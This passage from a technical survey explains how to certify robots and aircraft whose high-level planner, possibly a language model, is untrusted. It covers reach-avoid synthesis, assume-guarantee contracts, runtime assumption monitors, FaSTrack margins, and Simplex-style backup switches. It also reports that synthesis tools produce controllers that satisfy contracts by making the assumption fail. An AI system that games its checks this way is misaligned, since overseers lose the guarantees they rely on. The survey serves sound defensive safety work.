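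Those runs also fall well short of a worst-case safety guarantee. Even in the easiest Doom world, 11% of runs failed, and the results do not distinguish harm from delay. The synthesised planner makes the best use of the skills it has, but the best available route may still be dangerous.

Other cooperative designs assume more about the world. Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, also train reach-avoid skills and have a logical planner arrange them. Their method requires actions with fully predictable effects and an environment that doesn't change between training and use.

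### When the order is known in advance

Designing the planner and skills together can give much stronger guarantees if the designer knows the order of tasks and has a good model of the motion. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) computes the exact set of states from which a system can complete a fixed sequence of reach-avoid tasks before a deadline, despite any disturbance within set limits.

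The computation runs backwards. It starts with the last task and finds the states from which the system can complete it, for every amount of time remaining. For the task before, reaching the target is not enough, because the system must also arrive in a state from which it can still complete the last task. If Tₖ is the target of task k and Fₖ₊₁(t) is the set of states from which the later tasks are feasible at time t, the effective target for task k is

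Tₖ ∩ Fₖ₊₁(t).

This target changes over time because Fₖ₊₁(t) shrinks as the deadline approaches. Repeating the step for each earlier task, back to the first, gives the feasible set for the whole sequence. In operation, the controller only has to keep the system inside the current feasible set and switch to the next task when the system reaches the effective target. It can follow another controller, such as an energy-saving one, and deviate from it only as far as the task requires.

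In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves in a plane at a speed of up to 1. It must visit a disc on the left and then a disc on the right within 10 units of time. Both discs have a radius of 2, and the gap between them is 8. At time 0, the effective target is roughly the half of the left disc nearer the right one. It shrinks to a single point by time 2, because any later arrival leaves too little time to cross the gap. The robot starts just under 1 unit from the left disc and can finish in about 9.2 units of time.

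In the opposite order, the robot would have to travel at least 15.6 units from the same start and would miss the deadline. No starting point works for both orders, because it would have to be within 2 units of each disc, and the discs are 8 units apart. In general, the states feasible for every order are the intersection of the feasible sets F(τ) for each order τ. This intersection is never larger than any one F(τ) and is often much smaller, and in this example it is empty.

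A planner that reveals the order gradually shrinks it further. Suppose the deadline is 12 and the robot starts midway between the discs. If it learns the order at once, it can complete either order in exactly 12 units. If it learns the order one unit late, it will have spent that unit either waiting, after which it cannot complete either order in time, or moving towards one disc, after which it cannot complete the order that starts with the other.

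The delivery robot gains speed in the same way. If the planner may order a turn at any junction, the robot has to pass every decision point at 4 m/s or less. If the planner instead gives it a route in advance that goes straight on at the next two junctions and turns at the third, the robot has 40 m more to brake, so it can pass the first decision point at up to √(16 + 2·1·40), or about 9.8 m/s.

This only works for small systems. The program of Chen, Li and Yin handles fewer than six dimensions, so it cannot handle the docking spacecraft, which has 13. Each of their examples took a few seconds on one graphics card. A change of plan is a more serious problem, because recomputing the feasible set does not help a robot that is already outside the new one. Gong, Li and Herbert (2025), in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, compute the permissible controls for each target and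 obstacle separately and then combine them, so the order of targets can change. In exchange for this flexibility, the result is no longer exact and may leave out some feasible states. Their method also covers what happens after the last task, when the system has to settle near a chosen point and keep avoiding obstacles indefinitely.

### Writing the planner's side into a contract

Most planners are neither synthesised from the skills nor tied to one sequence. Engineers can still ask such a planner to keep to certain rules, and state in an assume-guarantee contract what the system will deliver in return. A common language for this is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form

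(A₀ ∧ □A₁ ∧ □◇A₂) ⇒ (G₀ ∧ □G₁ ∧ □◇G₂).

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇ means "again and again, without end". The left side is the assumption, which combines a condition on the start, a rule that always holds and an event that keeps recurring. The right side is the guarantee and has the same three parts. Either side may list several recurring events. For the delivery robot, A₁ could be "no order to turn comes less than 16 m before the junction", G₁ "the robot never turns at more than 2 m/s" and G₂ "the robot delivers a parcel". Constructing a controller from this restricted form, GR(1), takes only polynomial time, while unrestricted temporal logic can require time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the specification.

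*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) automates two operations on such contracts. Composition derives a contract for the whole system from the contracts of its connected parts. The quotient derives what a missing part has to do from a goal for the whole system and the contract of the known part. If the known part is the skills, the quotient can be used to calculate the planner assumption instead of guessing it.

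Their example is emergency braking. A supervisor reads the distance d to the nearest obstacle and commands a speed u, and the car's actual speed stays within 0.5 m/s of the command. The goal for the whole system is a speed that would leave at least 1 m of clearance after one second. The quotient therefore requires the supervisor to keep u ≤ d − 1.5. It also requires the supervisor to command at least 2 m/s repeatedly when the road is clear, so that the car makes progress.

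Combining the contracts revealed a condition that neither one states. The supervisor receives a warning signal only when the obstacle is within 15 m. When the obstacle is 16 m away, the supervisor may command any speed from 1.6 to 3.2 m/s, but the car's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s. The combined contract is therefore valid only if the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever there is no warning. Nothing in ordinary traffic prevents an obstacle from being 17 m away, which would violate this condition.

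The two operations took about a second in this example. Running time rises steeply with the number of internal variables to remove: on one family of test problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than ten minutes. The computed conditions can also require more of the surroundings than necessary, which restricts the planner but doesn't endanger anyone. On random problems with non-trivial answers, the method found the exact requirement 35% of the time.

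### Broken assumptions

Any behaviour satisfies a contract of the form "A implies G" once A is false. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates this with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. Its contract assumes that nobody ever locks the connection and guarantees, among other things, that the two devices never have access at the same time. If somebody locks the connection for a moment, the arbiter no longer has to keep the devices apart, even after the lock is lifted, although the lock has nothing to do with that guarantee.

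The contract can avoid this problem with a milder assumption, that the connection is unlocked again and again. The arbiter can then wait for each lock to end, and all the original guarantees hold. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly because they make a controller possible, when assumptions should describe how the surroundings really behave. With planners, engineers might likewise assume 16 m of notice every time because it allows the robot to travel at 6 m/s, even if they have no evidence that the planner always gives it.

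A lower layer can also satisfy its contract by making the assumption fail. Suppose the delivery robot reports each junction to the planner only when the robot is 10 m away from it. The planner can't give 16 m of notice, so the contract no longer requires anything of the robot. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that do this, and instead constructs controllers that always leave the surroundings able to keep the assumption.

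### Detecting a breach in time

The usual response to these problems is to monitor the assumption while the system runs and fall back on something safer when the assumption fails. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes such a system and demonstrates it on a mobile robot in a factory-like setting. In the introductory example, the robot has to go from an assembly area to a loading area without being in the same region as an obstacle. It plans to go through an aisle, on the assumption that the obstacle stays in a walkway. The obstacle then moves into the aisle before the robot leaves the assembly area. The monitor checks the assumptions at every step, so it detects the change. The software relaxes the broken assumption to allow for that move, finds that a new skill for going through the walkway would make the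 task possible, and computes a new plan. If no new skill would help, it reports failure.

Whether the robot can recover depends on where it is when the obstacle arrives. If it had already been in the aisle, the obstacle would have broken the assumption and the safety rule at the same moment, and no monitor could have helped. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that periodic checks can't protect an assumption that may fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise requires a system to respond before intervention becomes infeasible. If detection and response together take time T, the recovery skill must work from every state the system can reach within T of the breach.

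Suppose the delivery robot travels at 6 m/s because the planner's map shows an open street, but a wall blocks it. The robot's camera can see the wall from 12 m away. Even if the robot brakes immediately, it hits the wall at √(36 − 24), or about 3.5 m/s. If it takes half a second to react, a safe speed v has to satisfy

0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 12,

which limits it to about 4.4 m/s. The monitor makes the wrong map harmless only if the robot drives as though the map might be wrong.

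Breaches in the planner's orders are easier to handle because the lower layer can check an order before acting on it, as the delivery robot does when it ignores late turns. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses the standard test for such checks, which permits an action only if it keeps both the contract and the fallback intact. In the design of Delgrange and colleagues, the lower layer could similarly store the dangerous pairs of entrance and exit, and refuse the right-hand exit to a robot that came in by the wrong entrance.

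If the monitor catches every possible breach in time, the system is safe whatever the planner does. The assumption then affects only how fast the system works and whether it finishes. If even one breach can go undetected for too long, safety still depends on the planner.

Some assumptions are impossible to monitor, such as "the connection is unlocked again and again". This is a liveness property, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. Engineers who want to monitor the milder assumption that made the arbiter possible therefore need to add a deadline, such as "within ten seconds". Evidence can also be missing or out of date, so *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends that a monitor distinguish between conditions that hold, have failed or are unknown. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) distinguishes failed assumptions from violated guarantees,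 so that engineers can tell whether the component or its surroundings went wrong.

The fallback has to be safe in the state where it starts. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that halts the robot at any violation and rejects every later command, so the planner can't override it. This works for an arm that can stand still safely, but a robot carrying a full mug may first have to put it down. The fallback also must not depend on the assumption that just failed. If the delivery robot discovers that its map is wrong and uses the same map to find a place to pull over, it may drive into another wall.

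## A quadrotor that must stay close to any path its planner draws

The planners so far have chosen from a short list of tasks. A flying robot's planner often draws a path through space instead, and the robot can't fly most such paths exactly. To work quickly, the planner treats the robot as a point that can change speed and direction instantly, but a real robot overshoots the corners. Engineers commonly allow for this by keeping the path some extra distance from obstacles, but a distance chosen by judgement isn't guaranteed to be enough.

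*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) replaced the judgement with a calculation. Before the flight, a program computes the tracking error bound, which is the greatest distance the aircraft can ever be from the planner's moving point, whatever path the point takes. The program also produces a controller that keeps the aircraft within this distance of the point. During the flight, any fast planner can move the point, as long as it keeps the point at least this far from every obstacle.

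### The pursuit game

Their example is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its state s has ten quantities: three for position, three for velocity, and four for the angle and rate of tilt along the two horizontal axes. The planner's point has a state p with only three, its coordinates. The calculation uses the relative state

r = s − Qp,

where Q fills in zeros for the seven quantities that the point lacks. So r holds the aircraft's position as measured from the point, along with the aircraft's own velocity and tilt. Along one horizontal axis, the relative position changes at the rate

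ẋᵣ = vₓ − bₓ + dₓ,

where vₓ is the aircraft's velocity, bₓ is the point's and dₓ is the wind. The aircraft can change vₓ only by tilting, and a tilt takes time to build up. None of the equations for r depends on where the aircraft is in the building, so one calculation covers every building and every path.

Herbert and colleagues treat the motion as a pursuit-evasion game, in which one side chases and the other tries to get away. The aircraft's controller is the pursuer. The planner and the wind are on the other side. If l(r) is the tracking error, meaning the distance between the aircraft and the point, the value of the game over T seconds is

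V(r, T) = sup_{γₚ, γ_d} inf_u max_{0 ≤ t ≤ T} l(r(t)).

The max is the largest error during the T seconds. The aircraft's controls u minimize this error, while the planner's strategy γₚ and the wind's strategy γ_d maximize it. Those strategies can respond to what the aircraft is doing now, but not to what it will do later. The answer holds for every path because it assumes the planner draws the path that is hardest to follow, though real planners rarely do.

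If the aircraft is agile enough to keep up with the point, V levels off at a limit, V∞(r), as T increases. An aircraft that starts in a state where V∞ is 1 m can always stay within 1 m of the point. V∞ measures the largest error over the whole future, and the largest error over any later part of that future can't be greater. V∞ therefore never rises while the aircraft responds as well as it can, so for any number c, the states with V∞ ≤ c form an invariant set. The aircraft's task only gets easier if the planner's choices or the wind are less adverse than the worst case.

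The minimum value of V∞ gives the tightest guarantee, but the aircraft has to start in a state with that value. Hovering exactly at the point is one such state.

The controller comes from the gradient of V, written ∇V, which gives the rate at which V rises as each of the ten quantities increases. Multiplying it by the rates at which those quantities are changing, g(r, u, b, d), gives the rate at which V itself is changing. The safest control makes that rate as low as possible against the worst planner command b and wind d:

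u* = argmin_u max_{b, d} ∇V(r) · g(r, u, b, d).

The program stores V and its gradient in a table before the flight, so finding u* takes about 5 milliseconds. For this quadrotor, u* is nearly always an extreme command, such as full tilt. The aircraft needs these commands only at the edge of the invariant set, and elsewhere engineers can use a gentler or more fuel-efficient controller.

Unlike the delivery robot, the aircraft stays safe if its planner cancels an order and then restores it. The set is invariant at every moment, so the planner can change its orders any number of times.

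### A bound of 0.81 metres

In the example, the point can move at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, the wind can reach 0.1 m/s in each direction, and the aircraft can tilt by up to 10 degrees. The resulting bound is 0.81 m in each direction.

A single grid covering all ten quantities would be far too large, but the equations split into three groups that don't affect one another, two with four quantities and one with two, so each group can have its own grid. In the journal version of *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) used about 6 million grid cells for each group of four, which took roughly 12 hours. A ten-dimensional grid of the same fineness would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ cells.

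Herbert and colleagues then simulated a flight between two places 24 m apart. The aircraft could detect obstacles only within 2 m, and each time it detected a new part of one, the planner drew a new path. The aircraft stayed within the bound throughout and hit nothing.

The planner must treat every obstacle as 0.81 m larger on each side, which closes any gap narrower than about 1.62 m. A corridor 2 m wide leaves a strip 0.38 m wide for the planner's point. The aircraft's half-width must be added to the 0.81 m margin, because the model gives only the position of its centre. The same margin applies even when the point moves slowly and steadily. The aircraft could easily follow such a point through a one-metre doorway, but the bound allows for a point that reverses at the worst possible moment.

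The goal shrinks in the same way. To guarantee that the aircraft itself has arrived, Chen and colleagues require the point to be inside the goal and at least as far from its edge as the bound. With a bound of 0.81 m, a landing pad less than 1.62 m across is too small for that guarantee.

Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. In the journal version's simulations, a car with a bound of 0.065 had errors below 0.05, and a quadrotor with a bound of at least 1.11 m had errors below 0.45 m. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the assumption of a worst-case planner and suggest relaxing that assumption in future work. For an uncertified planner, relaxing it would remove the reason for using the method, unless something else ensured that the planner behaved better than the worst case.

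### The planner's side of the contract

Herbert and colleagues say the method works with any planner, including a neural network, but the planner's point must not exceed 0.5 m/s in any direction and must stay clear of the enlarged obstacles. If the planner draws a path through a wall, the controller will follow it to within 0.81 m and fly the aircraft into the wall. If the point moves too fast, the error can exceed 0.81 m, and even a path clear of the enlarged obstacles may be unsafe.

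The point must not jump either, as it could when a new plan starts somewhere else. *Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems* (Siriya, Chen and Pu, 2024) lets the point jump when the planner replans, but only to places that the value function shows to be acceptable. *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis* (Schweidel, Yin and colleagues, 2022) states the general requirement for a related design: the planner must keep its state, its commands and the changes between successive commands within known limits.

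The lower layer can enforce all of this itself. It can reduce any commanded speed above 0.5 m/s to that limit, and it can hold the point where it is if the point's next position is not clear of the enlarged obstacles. Stopping the point is always allowed, because zero is a permitted speed, and the aircraft then stays within 0.81 m of a place whose surroundings are clear. With both measures, no planner command can cause a collision with a stationary obstacle. The planner can still leave the aircraft hovering until the battery runs low, so there is no guarantee that it will complete its task.

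The path check needs a map of obstacles that doesn't come from the planner, and sensors with enough range. The aircraft can be 0.81 m from the point, and the point needs another 0.81 m of clearance. The point can also move 0.05 m in the tenth of a second between updates. The sensors therefore need a range of at least 1.67 m. The simulated sensors reach 2 m, which is enough. If replanning takes a full second and the point keeps moving, the required range rises to about 2.1 m.

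The point can't always stop. In the journal version's car example, it moves at a constant speed and can only steer, so a path check would have to ensure that the point always has room to circle. Stopping also doesn't protect against a moving obstacle. Chen and colleagues say that the method handles moving obstacles as well as its planner does, so safety around people again depends on the planner.

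The remaining assumptions don't involve the planner. Chen and colleagues assume perfect sensing and a perfect model of the aircraft. Siriya and colleagues point out that the proof also needs the exact value function. The program only approximates this function on a grid.

### How the margin grows with speed

A simpler aircraft shows why the bound is so large. Suppose it moves along a line and can accelerate at up to a in either direction without having to tilt first. Let c be the point's top speed plus the wind's. The point has been moving right at full speed against the wind, and the aircraft is following at a distance E behind. Then the point and the wind both reverse. The aircraft needs 2c/a seconds to match the new motion, and in that time it moves (2c)²/(2a) = 2c²/a relative to the point. It starts at a distance E on one side of the point and must end no further than E on the other,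 so the smallest possible margin is

E = c²/a.

Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017) use the same kind of aircraft as an example in *Planning, Fast and Slow*. They limit their quadrotor's tilt to 0.15 radians, which limits its sideways acceleration to about 1.5 m/s². In wind of 0.1 m/s, the quadrotor needs a margin of 0.24 m to follow a planned point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s, so it can fly through gaps as narrow as 0.48 m. If the point can move four times as fast, at 2 m/s, the margin grows twelvefold to 2.9 m and the gap has to be nearly 6 m wide.

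The formula also helps explain the 0.81 m. A tilt of 10 degrees gives an acceleration of 1.7 m/s², so an aircraft that could tilt instantly would need a margin of only about 0.21 m. Most of the difference probably comes from the time the modelled quadrotor takes to tilt, during which the point can be moving away.

### Changing speed on the way

A single speed limit wastes time on a route with both open and narrow stretches. If 5 m of a 100 m route runs through a gap half a metre wide, the simple aircraft needs 200 seconds to fly the whole route at 0.5 m/s. If it flies the open 95 m at 2 m/s and only the gap at 0.5 m/s, it needs about 58 seconds, plus a little time to slow down.

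Fridovich-Keil and colleagues built a system that does this with several planners, each with its own top speed and margin. For each stretch of the route, the software tries the fastest planner first and switches to a slower one if the fast planner's margin doesn't fit between the obstacles.

Switching from a small margin to a large one is safe for the quadrotor, because the large margin contains the small one. Switching from large to small is harder. The aircraft may be too far from the point when the smaller margin comes into force, so it has to close in beforehand. Some vehicles have to move further away first. A car circling a point at a fixed speed on full steering lock can't turn tightly enough to spiral inwards, so it has to leave the circle, turn round and come back. The program therefore computes another margin that covers everything the vehicle might do while switching. When a stretch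 needs a slower planner, the software goes back and checks the stretch before it against this switching margin.

They demonstrated the system on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with motion-capture cameras measuring its position about 235 times a second. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles and stayed well within the margin, including when the margin changed. The pre-flight calculations took just over four minutes, because the model was simpler than the one with ten quantities.

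This arrangement gives an uncertified planner more ways to make mistakes. It might request the small margin while still moving the point at the higher speed, or request it while the aircraft is too far from the point. The lower layer would have to cap the point's speed at the limit for the current margin and delay the switch until the aircraft is close enough.

### Other ways to reduce the cost

Another approach limits how the point can move. Bohn, Hess and Hohmann (2025), in *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation*, describe an extension of FaSTrack that builds every path from a fixed set of short manoeuvres, known as motion primitives. The bound then doesn't have to allow for movements outside the set. They object that this also rules out many useful paths. But the restriction helps with an untrusted planner, because the lower layer can reject any manoeuvre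 that isn't in the set.

Chen and colleagues let the margin vary over time. In one of their examples, the planner controls the point's acceleration instead of its speed, and the calculation gives a margin that grows over the first 15 seconds instead of converging to a permanent bound. The planner can use a small margin for the next moment and larger ones for later parts of the path. This shortened a simulated flight to 13.4 seconds, from 14.6 seconds with a constant margin.

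Siriya and colleagues deal with forces that follow a pattern, such as waves acting on an underwater vehicle. Their calculation includes the timing of the waves, which the vehicle's controller can then use. Assuming instead that the waves could push their hardest in any direction at any time would be safe but may be too cautious.

Sum-of-squares programming makes the calculation easier but usually gives a larger margin. In *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2018) search for a polynomial V and a polynomial controller instead of using a grid. The relative state can't cross the surface V = 1 if V falls everywhere on it, for every command the planner is allowed to give. The method proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, which standard optimisation software can do efficiently. Some non-negative expressions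 can't be written that way, so the method may miss the tightest bound, but any bound it proves is valid.

For a car with five state variables, Singh and colleagues' polynomial method took about 5 minutes, compared with about 25 hours for the grid, but its bound was about 0.2 m looser. For a four-variable car, the polynomial method took 2 minutes and gave a bound of 0.3 m, while the grid took only 5 minutes and gave 0.1 m. The grid is clearly the better choice when it is practical. The polynomial method is useful for models such as the eight-variable aeroplane in the same paper, whose equations don't split into smaller groups.

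### Choosing the margin first

All these methods start from how the point can move and compute the margin. But engineers often know the margin they need, because they know how wide the doors are. With a slow grid calculation, they would have to guess a speed for the point, wait hours or days for the margin, and try again.

*Optimization Based Planner-Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2019) took a step towards reversing this. Wide limits on the planner lead to a large tracking error, which may carry the vehicle outside its safe region, but limits that are too narrow may leave the planner with no path. The paper's program computes the error bound as a function of the limits, then chooses the widest limits that remain safe with that error included. Schweidel and colleagues use a simpler loop that shrinks the limits and repeats the calculation whenever the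 safety check fails.

In a 2026 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, Bohn and colleagues solve for the speed directly by replacing the pursuit game with a captivity-escape game. The planner's point starts inside a circle around the vehicle, with a radius equal to the chosen margin. The point moves to escape the circle, and the vehicle moves to keep it inside. The program only has to determine whether the vehicle can do this forever, so it doesn't need to compute the largest error from every possible state.

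To answer it, the program looks for a closed boundary that the point can't cross. Part of the boundary is the stretch of the circle's edge where the vehicle can always keep the point inside. The program traces curves backwards in time from the ends of that stretch. Along these curves, the best efforts of the two sides exactly cancel. If the curves meet and close off a region, a point inside it can never escape. Whether the curves meet depends on how fast the point can move, so the program can solve for a speed at which they do.

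In their example, the vehicle always moves at 1 m/s and can turn through at most one full circle per second. The point can move in any direction. For a margin of 0.25 m, the point's speed must be about 0.10 m/s. This speed is so low because the vehicle can't slow down. Even if the point stands still, the vehicle has to circle it at a radius of at least 0.16 m, which leaves only 0.09 m of the margin.

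Computing this speed took 1.79 seconds of processor time, and computing the margin from a given speed took 18 seconds. On a very fine grid, FaSTrack's grid method needed about three and a half days of processor time for a speed of 0.10 m/s and about 13 days for 0.50 m/s. The two methods gave practically the same region at the lower speed and slightly different ones at the higher speed. Bohn and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical error in the grid method and consider such errors a safety risk. The two versions of FaSTrack also give some reason for caution, because the journal version reports a larger bound for the ten-variable quadrotor (about 0.9 m, up from 0.81 m) even though it lets the aircraft tilt twice as far, which should make the planner's point easier to follow.

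Fixing the margin keeps narrow gaps usable but limits speed. With a margin of 0.25 m, the point can pass through any gap wider than 0.5 m, but it takes at least 100 seconds to travel 10 m. A lower layer can enforce the speed limit with the same clamp as before, set to 0.10 m/s, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner limiting its own speed.

The evidence for the method is narrower than for FaSTrack. The main example reduces to two relative coordinates, and the vehicle model includes no wind or other disturbance. Bohn and colleagues say the two methods also agreed on other systems they analysed, but they have not proved that the methods agree in general. They expect a faster program to find the speed in under 10 milliseconds, which would let a vehicle choose a new margin at each doorway. The vehicle would then face the switching problem Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe, because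 it must get closer to the point before it can rely on a smaller margin.

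## Backup controllers that can take over at any moment

The quadrotor's planner has to stay within the same limits throughout the flight, even when its path is easy to follow. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, instead lets an uncertified main controller run the machine until just before a trusted backup would be too late to prevent harm. A switch then hands control to the backup, which is a recovery skill such as braking to a halt. The main controller can be a single learned skill or a planner together with all the skills it calls.

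### The switch and its proof

Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe forever. The switch checks the state every Δ seconds. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) give a general rule for switching in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. The main controller keeps control for the next Δ seconds only if, whatever commands it sends, the system will stay safe during that time and be in R at the end. Otherwise the backup runs.

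Safety follows by induction. Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the main controller keeps control, the rule ensures that the system stays safe and is in R at the next check. If the backup takes over, the system stays safe and in R by the definition of R. A system that starts in R is therefore always safe. The proof assumes only that the main controller's commands stay within physical limits, such as a top acceleration, so the guarantee holds in the worst case, however often a planner cancels and restores its orders.

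Hobbs and colleagues describe a less restrictive version, which tests only the command the main controller has sent. If that command leads to a state in R, the switch lets it through.

The first of the proof's four conditions is a correct model, because R and the test both depend on predictions. Random disturbances weaken the result even if the model describes them correctly. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) presents a method that accepts a command only if the probability of harm over a fixed period stays below a chosen limit. That probability grows with the length of the period, so the guarantee cannot extend indefinitely.

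Sensor readings also have to be recent. If a position reading is half a second old, a robot travelling at 6 m/s is 3 m past the position the switch is using.

The main controller must not be able to bypass the switch, either by sending commands straight to the motors or by crashing a computer it shares with the switch. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) suggest running untrusted controllers on separate hardware, with a time limit in case one never produces a command.

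Finally, the backup has to work from every state in R. A backup that works from 99.9% of them is not enough, because an uncertified controller may steer the system into one of the remaining states.

### How the brake fixes the permitted region

The main controller can use only the states from which the backup can recover, so a better backup gives it more freedom. Take the delivery robot whose camera sees a wall from 12 m away and which needs half a second to react. With a brake of 1 m/s², it could travel safely at up to about 4.4 m/s. With a brake of 4 m/s², the condition becomes

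0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 12,

which allows 8 m/s. Both figures assume a steady speed during the half second. If the main controller might be accelerating at 1 m/s² during that time, the limits fall to about 3.9 and 7.5 m/s.

The brake also determines how long the main controller can stay in control. At 6 m/s, ignoring reaction time, the weak brake has to start 18 m from the wall and the strong one 4.5 m from it.

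A robot has to drive as though its brake were only as strong as engineers can certify, which may be 1 m/s² for a brake that usually manages 4. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this limit for path-following robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. While the robot is running, their system works out a safe region for the current conditions and switches between several backup controllers to give the main controller as much room as possible. The system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

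### Black-Box Simplex

Proving in advance that a backup works from every state in R can be very difficult, especially if the backup is itself a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by checking each backup plan during operation. A plan is a list of commands, the last of which the machine can repeat forever. The switch always holds one plan that it has already found safe, and each step goes as follows:

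1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The switch simulates the new plan. If the plan is safe for all future time, it replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the switch removes that command from the list unless it is the only one left.

The machine does what the main controller proposed if the switch accepts the new plan. If the switch rejects the plan or can't finish the simulation in time, the machine continues with the old plan.

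This proof is also by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command, and the switch only replaces one safe plan with another. Neither controller has to be correct. A bad backup controller gives the main controller less freedom, because the switch rejects more plans, but it can't cause harm.

A simulation has to end, so the switch must rely on something else to establish that the system will be safe afterwards. For a car, the plan can end with the car stopped at the side of the road. For vehicles that keep moving, a geometric argument is needed to show that they will stay safe.

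### Robots and F-16s that swap sides

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start around a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. They made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that computes their commands. In a test with seven robots, the backup controller produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. In a test with twelve, the switch overrode the main controller ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

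Each robot's plan ends with it moving in a straight line, and the switch accepts a plan only if the lines ahead of the robots don't cross. As stated, this test is too weak, because two robots travelling in opposite directions on parallel lines 1 unit apart would satisfy it and then come within 1 unit of each other. The backup sends the robots outwards from the centre, which makes such a case unlikely, but the safety proof requires a test that rules it out.

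The aircraft study uses a better test, which requires a plan to end with the aircraft flying nearly level and the distance between every pair having grown for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the square of the distance between them is a quadratic function of time that curves upwards, so once the distance starts to grow, it keeps growing.

Each aircraft is a detailed simulation of an F-16 fighter with 16 state variables. The main controller flies every aircraft straight across the circle, so they would collide in the middle. The backup controller uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers have mostly analysed with two aircraft at a time. Mehmood and colleagues compared using these networks alone with using Black-Box Simplex, which they set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

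| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but diverted every aircraft much further than necessary. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft closer to the main controller's straight-line paths.

These are simulations in which the switch's model matches the aircraft exactly. Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, simulating one aircraft runs about 55 times faster than real time. If a backup plan covers 30 seconds, simulating 15 aircraft one after another takes about 8 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every 2 seconds. Without faster code or several processors, the switch would often run out of time and the aircraft would follow stored plans.

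### Proving the backup in advance or checking its plans

Verifying a backup in advance requires one large proof that covers every state in R. The switch then only has to test whether a state is in R, which is quick. Hobbs and colleagues note that this proof often becomes intractable for complex systems, and that available methods may find a region much smaller than the true one.

Black-Box Simplex needs no proof about the backup controller. Engineers must instead trust the model, the simulation program, the stored plan and the argument about what happens after the plan ends. They also need a safe initial plan, which in the F-16 study was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

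Uncertainty makes the online check harder, because the switch must then compute every state the system might reach. For seven robots this took only about 2 milliseconds. But a stored list of commands does not correct for errors as they arise, so a small error in measured velocity widens the range of possible positions at each step. Long plans therefore need large margins, whereas a verified backup that responds to its sensors can correct its course.

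### Looking past the next step

Both kinds of switch can intervene when the main controller is acting safely. Suppose a van is parked ahead of the delivery robot and the main controller is about to steer round it. The backup brakes in a straight line, so at 6 m/s with the weak brake, the switch has to start braking 18 m from the van, even though steering would have been safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a common weakness of such designs, which check what the backup could do without taking into account what the main controller is about to do.

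A method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by simulating the main controller for some time, followed by the backup, and searching for the latest switching time that keeps the whole path safe. In the example, it might find that the robot can steer for four seconds, pass the van and then brake on open road. An older method, model predictive shielding, tests only a switch at the next step. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the main controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

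The simulation can be short because it only has to run until the path reaches a set in which the backup can keep the system. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that a path that is safe up to that point is safe for all future time. If no new path passes the test, the system follows the last one that did. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) points out that poorly constructed backup paths make the system switch too early.

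With an uncertified planner, this extra freedom can make the safety guarantee depend on an assumption about the planner. Once the robot is 10 m from the van, it can no longer brake in time and has to finish steering round it. In Kim and colleagues' version, the software keeps requesting commands from the main controller until the approved time runs out. This is safe in their model because the main controller always gives the same command in the same state. A language model might give a different command when queried again, so to keep the worst-case guarantee, the lower layer has to store the approved path and follow it without going back to the planner.

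### A backup for each layer

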